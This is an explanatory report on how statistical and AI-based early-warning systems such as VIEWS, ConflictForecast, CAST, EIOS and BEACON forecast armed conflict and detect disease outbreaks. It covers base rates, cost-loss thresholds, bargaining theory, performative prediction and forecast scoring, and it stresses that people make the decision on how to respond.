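# AI early warning of armed conflict and biological threats, and who decides the response

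## What an early-warning system does, from first signal to decision

An early-warning system uses people, data and software to detect a danger early enough to act on it. Governments, UN bodies and researchers run such systems for armed conflict and for disease outbreaks, including deliberate ones. The health systems are older. In April 1926 the Health Office of the League of Nations began printing telegraphed counts of cholera, plague, smallpox, yellow fever and typhus in a weekly bulletin. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, took over the bulletin in 1948 and still publishes it every week as the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Computer models of conflict came much later. Their results over the past two decades were disappointing, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, but advances in machine learning and in large language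 models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to read and write) have brought many data scientists back to the problem.

Armed conflict and disease outbreaks are hard to warn of for much the same reasons. Serious events are rare, so most warnings are not followed by one. The data are worst where these events tend to start, because war and poverty close clinics and drive out reporters. A quarantine or a troop deployment is expensive and disruptive even when it turns out to be unnecessary. Conflict and disease differ in how much an adversary can conceal. An army can hide its plans, and a government that reads a forecast about itself can change its plans. A virus leaves traces in the people it infects, although officials may suppress the reports and an attacker may conceal the release.

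### What the data count

Most conflict models are trained on one of two records of past violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts deaths. It defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force against each other and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year (Hegre 2023, *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system*). UCDP issues provisional figures every month and final ones once a year.

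ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin, counts events instead. It pays about 150 researchers around the world to log battles, bombings, attacks on civilians, riots and crackdowns. The glossary in ACLED's *CAST methodology* sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle, so a gunfight between two militias that kills nobody is a battle for ACLED but adds nothing to UCDP's count. This matters for any claim that a model foresaw a war, because the onset of a conflict (the start of serious violence in a place that was at peace or nearly so) can fall on different dates in the two records, or appear in only one of them. Both records also depend on reports from places where the fighting parties have reasons to lie. Panellists at a European Commission workshop in March 2025 warned that actors on the ground manipulate conflict data (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Conflict Early Warning*).

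Health authorities also have two kinds of source, which WHO's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), a guide for officials, treats as complementary. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics and laboratories routinely report counts of cases, tests or symptoms, using a fixed definition for each disease. Event-based surveillance involves searching news, social media and informal reports for signs of an outbreak, such as a cluster of adults severely ill with similar symptoms. It catches a wider range of hazards than indicator-based surveillance but also picks up more rumours and produces more false leads.

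### The main systems

Three systems publish regular conflict forecasts, all drawing heavily on past violence. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, predicts deaths in state-based conflict 1 to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service use it. CAST, ACLED's Conflict Alert System, predicts the number of violent events in every country and its provinces for each of the next six four-week periods. Its users include UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes ConflictForecast, which adds newspaper articles to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) death counts. Its makers, in Barcelona and Cambridge, offer it to practitioners and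 regional experts as a benchmark for 180 countries, according to Conflict Forecast's *The Project*.

For disease, the largest system is WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which gathers public reports of health threats. It serves more than 110 member states and about 30 organisations, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. The Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON), at Boston University, publishes outbreak reports that more than 100 government and multilateral health organisations use, according to BEACON (2026). EIOS has also received these reports since November 2025. EPIWATCH, at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, scans open sources with AI to give researchers and health authorities early signs of epidemics.

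### Forecasting, detecting and projecting

People use "early warning" for three tasks that need different evidence. Forecasting means estimating the chance of an event that has not begun, such as a civil war in a country now at peace. Detecting means finding an event that has begun but that no authority has yet recognised. Projecting means estimating how a known event will develop.

Much of the success of conflict models comes from projecting the course of conflicts that have already begun. In late 2025, PRIO (2025) published the ten countries where VIEWS expected the most battle deaths in 2026, from Ukraine (28,300) down to Burkina Faso (1,200). All ten already had an armed conflict. Ranking them correctly takes skill, but a different skill from predicting which country will go to war next. The Economist reports that CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no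 bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, but criminal factions had already been fighting there. Corrado Scognamillo of UNDP's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that the team finds three public models, including CAST and VIEWS, useful only once strife is under way, and that all models seemed unreliable at predicting the onset of a new conflict. The economists Mueller and Rauh attribute this difficulty to the low baseline risk of countries that have been peaceful.

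Outbreak systems mostly detect outbreaks that have already started. Cases can go unreported for weeks. In June 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some health zones that had only just begun to report cases had patients who had fallen ill in early May, according to WHO. Enthusiasm can lead people to describe detection as prediction. BEACON's team has written of refining its language model to catch "the next big thing" before it starts, but the work it describes is finding and explaining outbreaks that have started. Some conflict systems also rely on detection. The European Commission's researchers are building a monthly "thermometer" of tension between states, based on diplomatic disputes, threats and military manoeuvres that have already taken place.

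### From signal to action

Public health has the clearest names for these steps. In WHO's guide, a signal is the first sign of a possible event, before anyone has checked it. A signal that passes the check becomes an event, and an event becomes an alert if it needs intervention after a risk assessment. In wider use, an alert is any signal, checked or not, that someone passes to a person who should investigate or act on it. The wider meaning suits conflict better, because forecasts of fighting reach officials without a check like WHO's.

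Software now does most of the collecting. EIOS draws on tens of thousands of public online sources and processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day, according to *Collaboration*, a WHO web page on the system's technology. Tips from analysts, partner organisations and the public still make up nearly half of what BEACON eventually publishes. Web software also misses whatever never reaches the web, so WHO has been working with the UN's technology office on transcribing radio broadcasts. People also decide early on which sources, languages and diseases to watch.

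A filter or a model then reduces the material. EIOS sorts articles under hundreds of themes using word rules in several languages, and extracts place names. WHO has listed automatic anomaly detection and a relevance score that learns from analysts' examples as projects under development. According to the EIOS newsletter, the version released in autumn 2025 integrates AI. At BEACON, a language model called PandemIQ Llama helps extract how severe, reliable, relevant and recent a report is, and Boston University says AI assigns a potential threat level. A conflict model instead produces a number, such as how many battles to expect in a province next month. Clinic counts need no AI. One suspected case of viral haemorrhagic fever is enough to make a signal immediately, while for acute jaundice staff compare the weekly total with a threshold.

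Software influences this step more than any other today, because an article it ranks low may never reach a person. Three issues of WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) give an idea of the scale.

| Week in 2026 | Raw signals scanned | Categorised for closer assessment | Escalated | New events verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June (WHO) | about 666,000 | 36 | 23 | 4 |
| 29 June–5 July (WHO) | about 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
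| 17–23 August (WHO) | about 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 |

That comes to about one newly verified event for every 250,000 raw signals. The ratio is approximate because an event verified in one week may have started with a signal from an earlier week. The counts also don't show how many real outbreaks were among the items that went no further.

People verify the signals. Under WHO's guide, staff do this within 24 hours by telephoning or visiting whoever reported the signal. They check whether the source knows about health, whether independent sources agree, whether the report gives persons, places and dates, and whether the symptoms make sense. They then accept the signal, discard it, or mark it as undetermined and look for more information. BEACON's analysts also verify every outbreak signal themselves. The workload depends on who reports the signals. In Fiji, where only health workers reported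 signals in the year after Cyclone Winston, 88% were verified as true. During a two-year Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, teams had to investigate about 280 signals a day, one by one. About 16% of the 195,601 signals turned out to be suspected cases, and 804 of those were confirmed or probable Ebola.

A forecast of war cannot be verified in this sense, because the event has not happened yet. Analysts can instead examine the inputs and compare the result with what they know of the region. RAND, an American think-tank, had its new AI system estimate the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, and the system put it at 20%. Nobody had vetted the inputs or the output, a step that is customary when government agencies commission forecasts.

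Risk assessment should follow within 48 hours of verification and take about an hour. Trained district staff consider the hazard, who has had contact with it, and the setting, for instance vaccination coverage or a nearby refugee camp. WHO also makes its own initial assessment of every verified event, according to its *Alert and response* (2026). Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border health threats, a state must assess an event on its own territory with a set decision instrument and notify WHO if the event may amount to an international emergency, as WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) explains. A model can gather facts for these assessments and suggest a threat level, but officials sign them.

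The warning then has to reach the people who can act on it. WHO uses a secure site for governments as well as public bulletins. Language models are well established as a tool for drafting warning reports. At BEACON, editorial staff select the verified signals, PandemIQ Llama drafts the report, and experts correct it and add context before publication (Kennedy, 2026, *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*). Conflict warnings go to desk officers and diplomats, many of whom do not use the new tools. In a survey for the Brussels workshop, most policymakers said they regularly worked with quantitative data, but a lack of access, training and trust in the data meant that few had adopted AI.

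People still choose the response almost everywhere. WHO's guide recommends that national health authorities be at the forefront of decisions, and *How artificial intelligence can support peace* (Hegre, 2026) presents AI as a way to improve the information decision-makers rely on. An exception is the pre-agreed trigger, a threshold that releases money or starts a measure without a new decision once the data cross it. Acting on a warning also takes staff, vehicles and money. Schvitz and colleagues report a persistent gap between warning and action in conflict prevention, which participants attributed to limited funds, policymakers' resistance to algorithms and a lack of political will. WHO lists insufficient capacity to respond as a common mistake in outbreak warning.

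### One alert, followed through

In an invented case, a local news site reports on a Monday that six gold miners have died of fever and bleeding near a border town. Software picks up the article within the hour, tags it as a possible haemorrhagic fever and attaches the town's name. If the story had run only on local radio, the software would probably have missed it, and the warning process would have ended there. The process could also have ended if the software had confused the town with one of the same name in another province, where an old outbreak was winding down, and filed the article as a duplicate.

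An analyst in the capital sees the item on Tuesday and rings the district health officer, who does not answer. The signal goes into the log as undetermined. A warning can be lost at this stage because nobody is working on it, even though nobody has rejected it. On Thursday the officer calls back to say that eight people are now dead and a nurse is ill. The risk assessment takes an hour and the result is "high", but the cause remains unknown because the blood samples have to travel along a road that a militia controls.

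The ministry must decide whether to notify WHO. Notification may bring help, but it may also lead other countries to close their borders, which could reduce the foreign currency the mine earns. The minister prefers to wait for the laboratory result, which takes nine days. When it comes back positive, the minister orders isolation wards and a search for contacts, but the response team has no fuel. Nearly three weeks pass between the article and the isolation of the first patient, and the software accounts for one hour of that time.

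A conflict alert about the same district would stall at different points. Suppose that a model raises the chance of fighting there over the next three months from 2% to 9%. The desk officer who receives the figure has nobody to call. The officer has to tell a superior that the risk has more than quadrupled but that fighting is still unlikely, and whoever sends mediators at those odds must accept that the trip will be unnecessary ten times out of eleven. The government concerned may also read the forecast. Scognamillo fears that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, and that forecasts can draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. When the UN's migration agency predicted in April 2026 that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months, it published the forecast with reduced geographic detail.

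## What theory says about the limits of warning

Some limits on early warning follow from arithmetic, and others from the way rivals bargain. They apply to any system, however good its software.

### Why most warnings of rare events are wrong

Suppose conflict breaks out in 5 of 1,000 country-months (one country observed for one month) in countries at peace, a base rate of 0.5%. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found the same rate in countries more than two years past their last conflict, counting even a single conflict death as an outbreak. If a model catches 80% of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of the 995 quiet months, it gives 4 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 4 in 54, or about 7%.

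The model in this example is quite good. It flags 80% of onsets and only 5% of quiet months, so an alert multiplies the odds of an onset by 16. The odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, before the alert and 16 to 199 after it, which is still only about a 7% chance. The same model's precision changes a great deal with the base rate. The base rates below come from Mueller and Rauh's data.

| Setting | Onsets per 1,000 country-months | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
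|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten years since the last conflict | 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| More than two years since the last conflict | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| All months at peace | 38 | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| Just after a conflict has ended | 400 | 320 | 30 | 91% |

A warning system can therefore achieve high precision simply by covering many countries that have just stopped fighting, where officials hardly need a model to see the danger.

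The threshold for raising an alert also matters. If 5 of every 1,000 months contain an onset, a model with a higher threshold might catch 40% of onsets and flag 1% of quiet months. It would raise 2 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 17%, and miss 3 of the 5 onsets. With a lower threshold, it might catch 95% of onsets but flag 20% of quiet months, producing about 200 false alerts and a precision of 2%. For half its alerts to be correct while it still catches 80% of onsets, a model could flag only 4 of the 995 quiet months. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that catches almost 90% of civil wars a year ahead while flagging 20% of quiet cases. Since civil wars begin in roughly 2% of cases, about 11 of every 12 alerts would be false, and the article says governments and international agencies have very little tolerance for false alarms.

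Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. A model that never warns would be right in 995 of the 1,000 country-months, compared with only 949 for the model in the example. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) therefore scores crisis models, and sets their warning thresholds, according to how much a policymaker minds a missed crisis compared with a false alarm.

An alert is more likely to be right if it covers a longer period or passes a second, independent check. A steady monthly risk of 0.5% adds up to nearly 6% over a year, so an alert for some time in the next twelve months will be right more often than one for the next month, but it gives officials less information about when to act. Outbreak teams can make the second check by telephone, though no such check is possible for a forecast of war. If the calls confirm 90% of the true alerts in the example and mistakenly confirm 10% of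 the false ones, the precision rises from 7% to 42%.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Whether a precision of 7% is good enough depends on what the alert is for. Weather forecasters have a standard way of working this out, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply to Aesop's fable. If the villagers run up the hill, they lose *C*, the value of their working time, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home, they lose sheep worth *L* when there is a wolf and nothing when there isn't. With a probability *p* of a wolf, staying at home costs *pL* on average. Running is therefore the better choice when *C* is less than *pL*, that is, when

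*p* > *C* / *L*

Roulston and Smith value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600. The threshold probability for raising the alarm is then 10%, so the boy would have been right to shout even if nine in ten of his shouts were false alarms.

Running up the hill always saves the sheep in this version. Mediators and peacekeepers often fail. If a response works with probability *e*, it averts a loss of only *eL* on average, and the rule becomes

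*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict does $100 billion of damage and that a month of prevention costs $1 billion. If prevention works one time in four, the formula gives a threshold of 4%. When they tried every possible threshold on their model's forecasts for 2005 to 2020, total costs were lowest at 4.7%. If prevention works only one time in twenty, the formula gives 20%, and the lowest-cost threshold on their forecasts was about the same. With the less effective response, about 10 interventions a month would be justified instead of 25, and they would save about $1 trillion over the period instead of $13 trillion.

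The same forecast can therefore justify one response and rule out another. In an invented example, a war would cost $10 billion and the alert means there is a 7% chance of one.

| Response | Cost | Chance that it prevents the war | Act if the risk is above | Justified at 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting from the region | $0.5 million | 0.5% | 1% | Yes |
| A team of mediators | $5 million | 2% | 2.5% | Yes |
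| A peacekeeping force | $1 billion | 25% | 40% | No |

Sending the peacekeepers in response to this alert would be a mistake, even though they are by far the most effective of the three. A health ministry faces the same choice when it can either send a laboratory team to a border town or close the border.

CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, adds that a forecast has its greatest relative value for users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate. Without a forecast, these users would have no reason to prefer always acting over never acting. In countries long at peace, the base rate is well under 1%, so a model should be most useful for choosing where to take measures that cost very little relative to the loss they could prevent.

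The least well-supported number is *e*. Mueller and Rauh note that nobody systematically measures prevention efforts in countries without a recent conflict, so the 25% and the 5% are assumptions. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, also uses an assumed effect of prevention. Its simulations give returns of $26 to $75 for every dollar spent on prevention in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in countries with it. The returns are so high partly because a country that has fought one war is likely to fight another, so the simulations also count the damage averted from later wars. Because the effect of prevention is an input to the simulations, these returns are not evidence that outsiders can prevent wars.

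The best threshold for warning rises if false alarms erode trust and falls if the priority is avoiding ruin. When Roulston and Smith assume that fewer people obey warnings as false alarms become more common, the best threshold rises above *C*/*L*. In their simplest case, with a very cheap response, it reaches 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as the precaution. Average losses are lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of quiet days, but the worst total losses are smallest when it gives them on 23%. A government that could survive many wasted precautions but not one catastrophe has good reason to accept the higher rate of false alarms.

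A forecaster who issues only "warning" or "no warning" makes assumptions about costs, losses and trust on behalf of every recipient. Roulston and Smith propose publishing the probability and letting users set their own thresholds. A model can supply *p* if it is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time. But whose losses should count in *L* is a moral question, and a model cannot determine that from its data.

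### What rivals hide from each other

The parties to a dispute react to what people believe about it, whereas a natural outbreak does not. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth $100, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that fighting would cost each of them $20. A war is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

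Fearon's main explanation for why states may still fight is private information. A state knows more than its rival about its own weapons, its plans and how much loss it will bear. The rival cannot learn this by asking, because even a state that would rather give in has good reason to claim that it will fight. Mobilising troops or signing an alliance is more convincing, because a state that was bluffing would be less willing to do it. The rival must still guess how much it can demand. A larger demand gains more if the other side gives way but makes war more likely, so even a careful leader may accept some risk of war. Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither side has private information. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

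Building on the first explanation, Gartzke (1999) expected researchers to become good at predicting crises but hardly better than chance at predicting which crises would turn into wars. Whatever both sides can see, such as the size of the armies, already shapes the terms they offer each other. A crisis must therefore turn into war because of something that at least one side cannot see, and outside observers usually know less than the parties do. The paper's title, *War Is in the Error Term*, refers to the statistical term for the part of an outcome that the variables leave unexplained.

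In Gartzke's worked example with the $100 prize, the chance of war was 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) showed in *Testing War in the Error Term* that this figure was wrong, because the state making the demand would also have to pay for a war and so asks for less. If its rival's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any amount from zero to *M* dollars, the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/*M*, which is 30% when *M* is $50 and 10% when it is $25. Coletta and Gartzke saw this as a problem for researchers, who cannot measure such costs well enough to know which percentage would confirm the theory. The result is mildly encouraging for early warning, because the chance of war differs between crises for reasons that analysts can partly observe, and the cost-loss rule needs only a probability. Knowing that one crisis carries a 30% risk and another 10% would be very useful, even if nobody could say which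 of them would end in war.

Models can still forecast a fair amount. They can rule out most pairs of states, which have nothing to fight about or no means of fighting. They can also identify disputes that are becoming dangerous and project the course of a war once fighting has started. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to the secrets might predict a war, which gives intelligence services an advantage over a model that relies on newspapers. Troop movements are visible from space but hard to interpret, because a state that wants a better settlement may mobilise just like a state that intends to attack.

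Gartzke's limit may be looser than it looks. The argument requires leaders' beliefs to be right on average. If leaders tend to make the same mistakes, an outsider can learn the pattern. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, cite a study of government bond yields which found that investors widely underestimate the risk of conflict and are then surprised when it comes. Gartzke would expect the surprise, but a model could correct an error that always goes in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues also write about civil wars, whereas Fearon and Gartzke had wars between states in mind. Gartzke notes in a footnote that broken or impossible commitments seem to matter more in civil wars. The shifts in power behind them, such as rebels handing in their weapons, often happen in public, so civil wars may be easier to foresee than wars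 between states.

Private information affects outbreak warning too. In the earlier example of the gold miners, the minister knew about the deaths and put off telling WHO.

### Warnings that change what happens

If a warning leads to action that prevents a crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm. In the example with 54 alerts, suppose that mediators respond to all of them and prevent 2 of the 4 wars that were coming. Only 2 of the 54 alerts would then count as correct, and measured precision would fall from 7% to under 4%. If the mediators prevented all 4 wars, it would be zero. Warnings can also help cause the conflicts they predict. United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* points out that a warning can stigmatise a country or serve to justify an intervention. If investors flee and militias arm because of a forecast, the war it helped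 cause is then counted as a correct prediction.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Suppose a country's risk of war is 40% if nobody acts, and each percentage point in the published forecast brings in enough help to lower the risk by 0.6 points. A published forecast of 40% would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 16%, but a forecast of 25% would lower the risk to exactly 25%.

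This solution fails when the response is all or nothing. Suppose mediators go only when the published risk is 20% or more, and their work cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. No single number is then right, because publishing 20% or more lowers the risk to 5%, and publishing anything less leaves it at 40%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes this kind of problem in forecasts of Covid-19 cases and calls it the prophet's dilemma. It proposes a separate forecast for each action, which here would be 40% if nobody goes and 5% if the mediators go. Both forecasts can be right whatever the reader decides, and the reader needs both to make the decision. However, only the forecast for the action taken can be compared with what happened.

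Evaluators have a few ways around the problem, though none is very satisfying for wars. The simplest is to test a model on past years in which nobody was using it. Mueller and Rauh do this, but warn that the results apply to a model in use only if its forecasts do not alter the risk. Another is to calculate the most that a system could have achieved. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), which deals with alerts about patients, counts the bad outcomes that follow a first alert. A perfect response would have prevented all of them, so the count is an upper limit, and the evaluator can scale it down for a response that works only some of the time. In the conflict example, the limit is 4 wars out of 5, and a response that works one time in four would prevent 1. An alert that comes an hour ahead counts the same as one that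 comes a month ahead, so the method is a poor way to compare models when the response takes time.

A proper experiment would be more convincing. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions change their own outcomes. Such tests are feasible where there are many cases, as in the American school districts in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), which predict which pupils may not graduate and then give them extra help, but wars are too rare. Suppose that a UN body responded to a random half of the alerts in the example and ignored the rest, and that responding halved the number of wars. It would need about 1,200 alerts to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Collecting them would take about ten years with 190 countries under watch, and longer in practice because alerts cluster in the same few countries. The UN body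 would also have to deliberately ignore hundreds of warnings.

### What a delay costs

Early in an outbreak, the number of cases tends to double at regular intervals. If it doubles every 7 days, a delay of 21 days allows three doublings, so the response begins with 8 times as many cases, such as 80 patients instead of 10. A delay multiplies the cases by 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. The same 21-day delay multiplies cases by 2.8 if the doubling time is 14 days, and by 64 if it is 3.5 days. The formula holds only while growth is unchecked. Growth eventually slows as people become cautious or immune, and some small outbreaks die out by themselves.

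The formula also shows which delays are worth shortening. In the gold-mine example, the software accounted for one hour of a delay of nearly three weeks. With cases doubling weekly, eliminating that hour would reduce cases by about 0.4%. Getting the laboratory result in two days instead of nine would by itself halve them.

The harm done by delay also affects whether a ministry should wait for proof. Suppose a response costs *C*, and waiting a week would show for certain whether the outbreak is real. If the alert is false, waiting costs nothing. If it is true, the ministry still pays *C*, and the extra week does harm *D*. Acting at once therefore costs less on average when *p*, the probability that the alert is true, is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if the week does nine times as much harm as the response costs, and 50% if the harm equals the cost.

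Wars have no doubling time, but responses to them still take time to prepare. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an alert that comes too late for the planned response as a miss, the same as no alert. This is the biggest problem for the most expensive measures. A peacekeeping force may take months to assemble, so the decision has to come early, when the probability of war is usually still low, but the force costs so much that only a high probability can justify it. By the time the risk reaches the 40% in the table above, it may be too late for the force to arrive before the fighting starts. Mediators can leave within days, and a much lower probability is enough to justify sending them.

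These arguments do not show how large the limits are in practice. The 80% and the 5% in the first example were assumptions, and if a model wrongly flagged 0.4% of quiet months instead of 5%, about half of its warnings would be correct. Gartzke's reasoning does not show how much of the risk of war stays hidden, particularly in civil wars. Theory also cannot supply the doubling time of the next outbreak or the number of days a ministry will take to respond. Those figures have to come from forecasts scored against events and from records of real outbreaks.

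## Statistical forecasts of armed conflict, tested against what happened

VIEWS, ConflictForecast and CAST all learn from past violence, but they predict different things, so their published scores cannot be used to rank them. A more informative test is to compare each system with a simple rule, such as predicting that next month will be like this month.

### How the three systems turn data into forecasts

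VIEWS makes monthly forecasts of deaths for whole countries and for grid cells half a degree wide, about 55 km by 55 km near the equator. It combines the separate forecasts of several machine-learning models. The inputs include past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions, according to PRIO's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for planning, but political sensitivities mean that the VIEWS team rarely learns how, as PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) acknowledges. Accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the forecasts help.

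ConflictForecast uses fewer kinds of data: news, past deaths and population. Mueller and colleagues collect articles that name a country or its capital in the title or opening paragraph. They have about 5 million from 1989 onwards, about 70% of them from BBC Monitoring. A topic model finds 15 groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "inflation" and "investment", and describes each article as a mixture of these topics. The researchers don't specify which topics matter for war. The system then averages the mixtures for each country and month. The weight given to news falls by a fifth every month, so it halves in about three months.

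The system feeds the topic shares, the history of deaths and the population into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has died in fighting in the past six months. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions. The system publishes the chance of at least one death in the next 3 or 12 months, the chance of "armed conflict", and a forecast of deaths per head. Armed conflict here means at least 0.5 deaths per million people in a month, which is 5 deaths in a country of 10 million and 100 in a country of 200 million. The forecasts do not cover invasions of one country by another.

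CAST uses ACLED's log of events to forecast battles, explosions and attacks on civilians separately. ACLED (2024) forecast 12,348 such events worldwide for July 2024, after forecasting 12,784 for June. Its July watch list covered Russia and Ukraine; Israel, Lebanon and Palestine; Brazil; India; and Cameroon, all of which already had organised violence. ACLED publishes each new forecast with a check of the previous month's.

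### Two contests

The VIEWS team has run two public forecasting contests. In the first, entrants predicted in advance how deaths in state-based conflict in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on common measures of error, most entries did worse than a no-change model, which predicts that violence will stay at its present level. The best individual entries were complex models that used large amounts of data. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

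A no-change model, which predicts that deaths will stay at their current level, can have a smaller total error than a forecaster who knows the true risks. Suppose that ten peaceful countries each have a 10% chance of a war that would kill 100 people next month, and that one of the wars breaks out. The informed forecaster predicts the correct average, 10 deaths, for every country. That forecast is off by 10 in nine countries and by 90 in the tenth, for a total error of 180. The no-change model predicts zero deaths everywhere, so its total error is only 100. If the errors are squared, as researchers often do, the informed forecaster does slightly better, with a total of 9,000 compared with 10,000 for the no-change model.

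In the second contest, the 2023/24 challenge, teams therefore forecast probability distributions instead of single numbers. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, with methods ranging from simple summaries of past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. For each place and month, a team normally supplied 1,000 possible death tolls, with more likely tolls appearing more often. The main task was to forecast July 2024 to June 2025 using data through April 2024. Teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. Most of the correct answers were zero. Historically, nobody died in state-based conflict in 87% of country-months or 99% of grid-cell months.

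### How to score a distribution

Two forecasts with the same average death toll can have very different implications for a government. Suppose forecast A gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while forecast B gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only A includes the possibility of a massacre.

The contest's main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For every number *x*, the forecast implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the death toll will be *x* or less. Once the actual toll *y* is known, the right answer is 0 for every *x* below *y* and 1 for every *x* from *y* upwards. The score adds up the squared gaps between the two:

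CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

If nobody dies, forecast A has a gap of 0.01 from 0 to 120, so it scores 0.01² × 120 = 0.012. Forecast B has a gap of 0.6 from 0 to 2, so it scores 0.6² × 2 = 0.72. If 120 people die, A scores 0.99² × 120 = 117.6. B has a gap of 0.4 from 0 to 2 and a gap of 1 from 2 to 120, so it scores 0.4² × 2 + 1² × 118 = 118.3.

A second measure, the log score, depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the range containing the actual death toll. Hegre and colleagues use 11 ranges, such as 0, 1–2 and 101–250, and add one imaginary draw to each so that a complete miss does not produce an infinite penalty. The table applies both measures to forecasts A and B, and to a forecast C, which gives zero deaths a probability of 100%. Lower scores are better on both measures.

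| Forecast | CRPS if nobody dies | CRPS if 120 die | Log score if nobody dies | Log score if 120 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99% none, 1% 120 deaths | 0.012 | 117.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| B: 40% none, 60% two deaths | 0.72 | 118.3 | 0.92 | 6.9 |
| C: 100% none | 0 | 120 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

If A's probabilities are exactly right, its average CRPS over many months is 1.188, compared with 1.200 for C. A's correct warning of a disaster therefore improves its result on the main measure by only 1%. On the log score, A does 18% better than C. The contest's third measure is based on the range that contains the middle 90% of the forecast, which is zero to zero for both A and C, so they get identical scores. A team that is good at spotting small risks of large wars could easily finish in the middle of the main ranking.

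### How simple rules did

Before scoring the entries, Hegre and colleagues tested several simple rules on 2018 to 2023. One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another projects the last known month forward, with a little uncertainty. A third, called Conflictology, takes a country's death tolls in the latest 12 known months and gives each of them a one-in-twelve chance of occurring in any future month. These are their CRPS results for countries:

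| Rule | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Conflictology | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so the first row also shows the average number of deaths per country-month. Conflictology's overall CRPS is 13% lower than the first row's.

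Projecting the last month forward worked well in 2019 but failed badly in 2023, probably because of Ethiopia. The input data for 2023 ended in October 2022, when the war in Tigray was at its height, and a peace agreement followed within days. The method therefore projected that month's death toll across a year in which far fewer people died. Conflictology had the same data but based its forecast on a full year of it, which included less violent months.

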